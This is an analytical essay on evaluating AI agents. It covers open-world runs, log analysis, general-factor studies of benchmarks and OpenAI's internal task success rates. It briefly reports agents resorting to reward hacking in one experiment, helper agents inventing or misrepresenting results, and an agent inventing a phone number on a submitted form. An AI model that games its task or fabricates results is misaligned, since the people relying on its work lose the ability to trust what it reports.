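Allowing people to help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved. In one experiment, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and resorted to reward hacking. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the model it trained could do calculations that weren't in its training data. This success shows what a person and an agent can do together, but it would be misleading as evidence of what the agent can do alone.

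People can also contribute before the run starts. The single prompt Google used to build its operating system was thousands of lines long. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. But people had already written the tests and much of the underlying software. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that simple operating systems are common student projects. Google's agents could therefore have copied existing code, and Google didn't report checking for this.

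### Reading the logs

Evaluators can answer some of these questions by reading logs, which show how an agent divided up the work, where it got stuck and whether it described its progress honestly. *Beyond Final Scores* found that agents with similar final results had been held back by different problems. In the CRUX research experiment, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught every case, so the finished papers contained no trace of them.

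But the logs of a long run can be too long for anyone to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues note that they can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to read 100 million tokens.

Evaluators therefore use AI models to search the logs. *Transect* (2026) warns that this can make an evaluation harder to understand, because the models produce more text to interpret, can overstate their confidence, and make errors that are hard to check. Human readers have biases too. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they may have more easily noticed failures that fitted their expectations, and disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Logs are therefore much better evidence that something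 happened, such as the invented phone number, than that nothing else went wrong.

### What better reporting can repair

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. Each addresses a real weakness, but most only partly:

| Recommendation | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| State what the test measures | Disputes like the one over the compiler | The result still covers only one task |
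| Record every human intervention | Unclear credit | Someone must decide which interventions count against the agent |
| Analyze and publish the logs | Claims that outsiders can't check | Nobody can read everything |
| Monitor the agent during the run | Harmful actions that people notice too late | Stepping in changes the run |
| Do trial runs first | Failures caused by a faulty setup | The agent may still fail in unexpected ways |
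| Report the cost | Successes that depend on a large budget | One price doesn't show how often the agent succeeds |

Publishing the logs and recording interventions probably help most, because they let critics check whether the evaluators described the run fairly. Google reported its costs but kept the prompt, code and logs private, so outsiders can't check how much the agents did themselves.

Monitoring is more useful for preventing harm than for measuring ability. If a monitor had noticed the invented phone number, the team could have supplied a real one before Apple received the form. But the rest of the run would then no longer have shown what the agent does when nobody corrects it.

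None of the six recommendations solves the problem of too few runs. When evaluators can afford repeated runs, Kapoor and colleagues suggest also reporting how success depends on the budget or the number of attempts. Evaluators who can afford only one run can at least report every earlier attempt, which costs almost nothing and would have addressed one of the main objections to Google's announcement. Kirgis and colleagues also want people with different expectations about AI to run these tests, since whoever runs a test chooses the task, decides when to help the AI and interprets the logs.

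## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on messy work

Long, realistic runs cost too much to repeat for every new model. Testers could skip most of them if scores on tidy tasks predicted the results. Psychologists have relied on similar predictions from test scores for a century, so defenders of tidy benchmarks have a good precedent.

### The precedent of intelligence tests

Lewis notes that IQ is a reasonably good predictor of academic achievement, job performance and even the risk of dying in an accident, although intelligence tests look nothing like a job. People taking them define words, continue series of numbers or press a button as soon as a light comes on.

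The usual explanation for why test scores predict job performance is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, now called *g*. In the simplest version of the theory, each measure has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and performance as an accountant has a loading of 0.5, the two will correlate at 0.4, even though accountants seldom have to define words.

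A test therefore doesn't have to resemble the work to predict performance on it, if both depend on the same factor. This is the best reply to the complaint that benchmarks are artificial. If AI systems that fix bugs well also tend to make good product decisions, the online shop can choose a system by its bug-fixing score without grading any memos.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

AI models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve of the study's benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could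 explain these correlations. In a version with three factors, one dominated, accounting for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

Four of the twelve, including GDPval and a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor. This supports the case for tidy tests, since exam scores predict how models rank on these work-like tasks nearly as well as scores on other work-like tasks do.

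However, scores can correlate without a general ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but tall adults don't know more words than short ones. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be better at everything because their developers had more data, more computing power and better methods. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the main factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%.

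*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a similar pattern with model size in place of date. Across 4,395 openly available models and 19 reasoning tasks, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation, and it tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

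A general factor remains after these adjustments, but part of it reflects how new or large a model is. That part helps a forecaster, who can expect next year's models to beat this year's at almost anything, but it doesn't help a shop owner choose between two models of similar size released in the same month.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

It is harder to predict results that played no part in finding the factor. Several teams have tried this with different methods.

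Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts all models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it deals with the problem that old and new models seldom take the same tests. They assume that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a program found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fitted them best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that overlap with both.

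They then checked the index against METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and predicting the horizons of the rest. The index predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. It was less accurate for models with unusual strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index value implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images.

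*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* argues that a single number leaves out too much. Its method, ADeLe, rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities that researchers chose in advance, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. A rubric for each ability describes the increasing levels of demand. Researchers then measure how quickly a model's success falls as each demand rises, and compare this profile with a new question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. For example, a model that knows chemistry but has weak attention would probably fail a chemistry question buried among irrelevant details.

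Kearns tried to predict stronger models' scores from those of weaker ones. Kearns withheld one of the 19 tasks and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. The lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task were then used to learn which abilities mattered for it and to predict the top 20%. Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and tested whether several factors predicted its scores better than a single factor.

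| Study | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Time horizons of withheld models | Explained 85% of the variation; the median single benchmark explained 62% |
| ADeLe Team | Success on questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.73 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
| Kearns | The highest scores on a withheld task | Average squared error of 1.16; an earlier method had 1.47, and model size alone 3.56 |
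| Zhu | Scores on a withheld benchmark | Several factors had a squared error 0.037 lower than one factor |

The results use different measures, so they can't show which method is best. ADeLe's figure is the chance that the method rates a question the model got right as a more likely success than one it got wrong. The figure was 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks, so accuracy fell only slightly on unfamiliar tasks. Kearns's lower error could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64), though Kearns presents it as an improvement over the earlier method. Zhu's gain is small compared with the error of about 1 from always guessing the average, and it became a loss with some prediction methods.

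Overall, tidy tests predict other tests well, and a combination of many predicts better than one alone. But a program or a model judge produced every score in the table, including those for work-like tasks.

### Why agreement among tests is not enough

Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because they have compared scores with school and job outcomes. If they had only compared IQ tests with one another, they would have found the same general factor but wouldn't know whether it mattered at work. Similarly, finding a general factor among AI benchmarks doesn't show whether it predicts performance on messy work.

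Another limitation of factor analysis, the ADeLe Team points out, is that it can find only abilities on which the models differ. Suppose no current AI system notices when a manager's request rests on a false assumption. Every system would fail any test of this, so the results would not vary and no factor would appear. The general factor would look as strong as before, even though this weakness could spoil much of the systems' work at the shop.

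The track record of human tests as predictors doesn't transfer to AI either. Lewis argues that a general factor works within each group because human brains resemble one another, and so do language models. Giving IQ tests to models, or AI benchmarks to people, would reveal something, but much less. A person who passes a bar exam can usually also keep an appointment and remember a client's name, but an AI model that passes may not be able to.

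*Position* adds that the theory behind human tests treats mistakes as random, whereas AI models often make systematic ones. A tired student who misreads one question will probably read the next one correctly, but a model confused by a particular wording may fail every time that wording appears. Adding more questions in the same style won't average out this kind of error, so the score may not predict how well the model handles customers' emails, which may be written in a different style.

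Training on test-like tasks can weaken the correlation further. Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on general ability and real work has a loading of 0.6, so they correlate at 0.48. Developers then train their models on tasks like those in the benchmark, which raises benchmark scores but doesn't improve performance on real work. If these gains are unrelated to general ability and vary between models as much as the original scores did, the variance of the scores doubles and the correlation falls to 0.48/√2, or about 0.34.

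If every developer gains the same number of points, the correlation stays at 0.48 and the ranking doesn't change, but every score now overstates how well the model works. A benchmark can therefore still help people choose between models after its scores have stopped being a good measure of what each model can do.

### A test battery from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) borrowed more from psychology in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the dominant account of how human abilities fit together, which psychologists built from decades of factor analysis. It covers ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth up to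 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

Choosing in advance which abilities to test avoids a limitation of factor analysis, which can only find abilities that the benchmarks already test. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Factor analysis could not have found this weakness from benchmarks on which every model starts afresh with each question.

Critics object mainly to the percentage. Lewis notes that there is no correct way to weight mathematics against verbal skill in measuring general ability, and the ten equal weights used by Hendrycks and colleagues have the same problem. A system that scores 60% on every ability gets the same total as one with full marks on six abilities and zero on four. If the missing abilities included long-term memory, the second system would have to relearn the shop's business every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues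 acknowledge that a high total can hide such gaps.

The ADeLe Team objects instead that the approach doesn't rate how much of each ability a task demands, so a score of 57% doesn't help anyone predict whether a system can prepare a particular price quote. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to define human-level intelligence, not to forecast economic value. But before anyone uses the battery to predict work, it needs evidence that its scores predict results on the job, as much as any other tidy test does.

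### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Some of the best evidence on outcomes comes from AI companies, which can see whether agents finish the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI published two reports on this in 2026. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, appeared in September and describes the method. An AI classifier examines tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, and the tasks are grouped by how long a person would have needed. The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. People often helped the agents. In the previous six months, they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

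In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that agents working unaided completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Because these are real tasks whose results people wanted, the figures are better evidence about OpenAI's research than any benchmark score. But they leave out tasks with no clear outcome, which are probably messier than average. The classifier is also a model judge and has the weaknesses of one. And OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well agents choose what to research.

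The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for complex code that runs finished models. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, and coding makes up the rest, overall success rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Some of OpenAI's gain could have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

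### How large is the gap?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the relevant models' benchmark horizons are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. Naam attributes the gap to automatic scoring, which favors clear-cut tasks.

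A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures also gives a large gap. It treats the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draws the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
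| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

METR's longest horizon for a public model is 27 hours at 50% success, about twelve times the October figure. The implied horizons at 80% success are much less certain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation.

Naam's ratios are also uncertain because they use benchmark horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index rather than measured by METR. Ho and colleagues' formula for estimating these horizons is exponential, so an error of 0.3 on their original scale, about half a year of progress, changes the horizon threefold.

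Another objection is that delegated work may include more impossible tasks than a benchmark does. Researchers may hand over awkward jobs and long shots because trying takes little effort, while a benchmark builder tries to remove any task that can't be solved. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind them doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must complete 80/85, or 94%, of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, this alone cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would be if every task were possible. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%.

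OpenAI and METR may also estimate hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its 2025 comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it rates at two hours could be rated at ten hours or more by METR. That difference could explain most or all of a twelvefold gap.

But METR's own data support part of Naam's argument. Kinniment and colleagues got results closer to OpenAI's figures on the costlier tasks, where models did worse. This fits the view that cheap, tidy tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are. Researchers' choices about what to delegate can't explain the result, because METR set the tasks.

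Naam is therefore right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over 27-hour jobs and expect half of them to be finished. But the ratios of 33 and 41 don't measure how much messiness harms performance, because they are also affected by impossible tasks, differences in how human time was measured, and errors in the conversion. OpenAI could separate these effects by having its own researchers attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks. Their success rate would show how many of the tasks were possible, and their times would replace the classifier's estimates.

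### From finished tasks to finished products

An agent can finish many tasks without helping anyone get more done. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The best models' 50% horizon was then around 50 minutes, and few readers would have predicted a slowdown from that figure.

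The result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that newer models probably speed developers up, but that the trial's design no longer gives a reliable estimate. In the follow-up study, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would cut her total from ten hours to eight, but if she withheld those four tasks, the study would find no benefit.

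Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose a developer needs an hour for each of three tasks. If she gives all three to agents and the agents all finish after two hours, each task appears to have taken twice as long, although she has finished the work in two hours instead of three. METR is changing the design and exploring other methods, such as analyzing the records of agents' work.

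Field data avoid some of these problems because nobody has to agree to work without AI. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The measure that is easiest to count increased most. Some of the extra activity may be many small changes in place of one large change a programmer would once have made. Some may be useful code that people still have to review, test with customers and decide whether to release. At the online shop, an agent could write five new features in a week, but the owner would still need to find out which of them customers want. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, since one good release can be worth more than ten minor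 ones.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's internal data also show an elevenfold increase in agents' running time, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Neither the running time nor the survey shows how much faster OpenAI's research is moving.

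### Rank, rate and level

Whether benchmark scores predict performance on messy work depends on what someone wants to learn from them. A buyer wants to know which system is better, a forecaster how fast systems are improving, and a manager what a system can do now.

Ranking systems is the easiest use of benchmark scores, because it requires only that systems with higher scores usually do better work. The strong correlations between benchmarks support this, and OpenAI's newer agents have improved on both tests and the tasks its researchers give them. If one system scores far higher than another on a broad index, it is very likely the better choice for most work. A specialty such as coding, or extra practice on similar tasks, can easily reverse the order when scores are close. No public study has yet ranked many models by the results of real work and compared that ranking with the one benchmarks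 give.

Measuring the rate of progress also requires the relationship between scores and ability to stay the same over time, and Lewis doubts that it does. Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, but new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time. These benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and they test what reasoning models do best. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the new benchmarks.

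OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the benchmark trend against real work. The implied 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's estimate for its own tasks is 3.6 months, with an interval extending to 4.9. Benchmarks may therefore overstate the pace of progress only somewhat, even though the horizons themselves are very different. The implied 80% horizon, however, hardly grew, which fits Naam's claim that progress at high reliability has been much slower than forecasts assumed. Both calculations rest on two success rates per month and a changing mix of tasks, so the trend estimates are unreliable and better data are needed.

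The level of ability is the hardest to infer, because correlations between tests don't show it. An employer can't tell from an IQ of 115 how many invoices someone will process correctly without a record of how people with similar scores did at that job. The shop owner could build such a record for AI by giving several systems the same fifty jobs from last year, including some with vague instructions, and noting which results she would have used. If the number of usable results rose steadily with benchmark scores, she could estimate from a new system's score how well it would do. She would still have to check a few jobs with each new system, because its developer may have raised the score by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark but not her shop's jobs.
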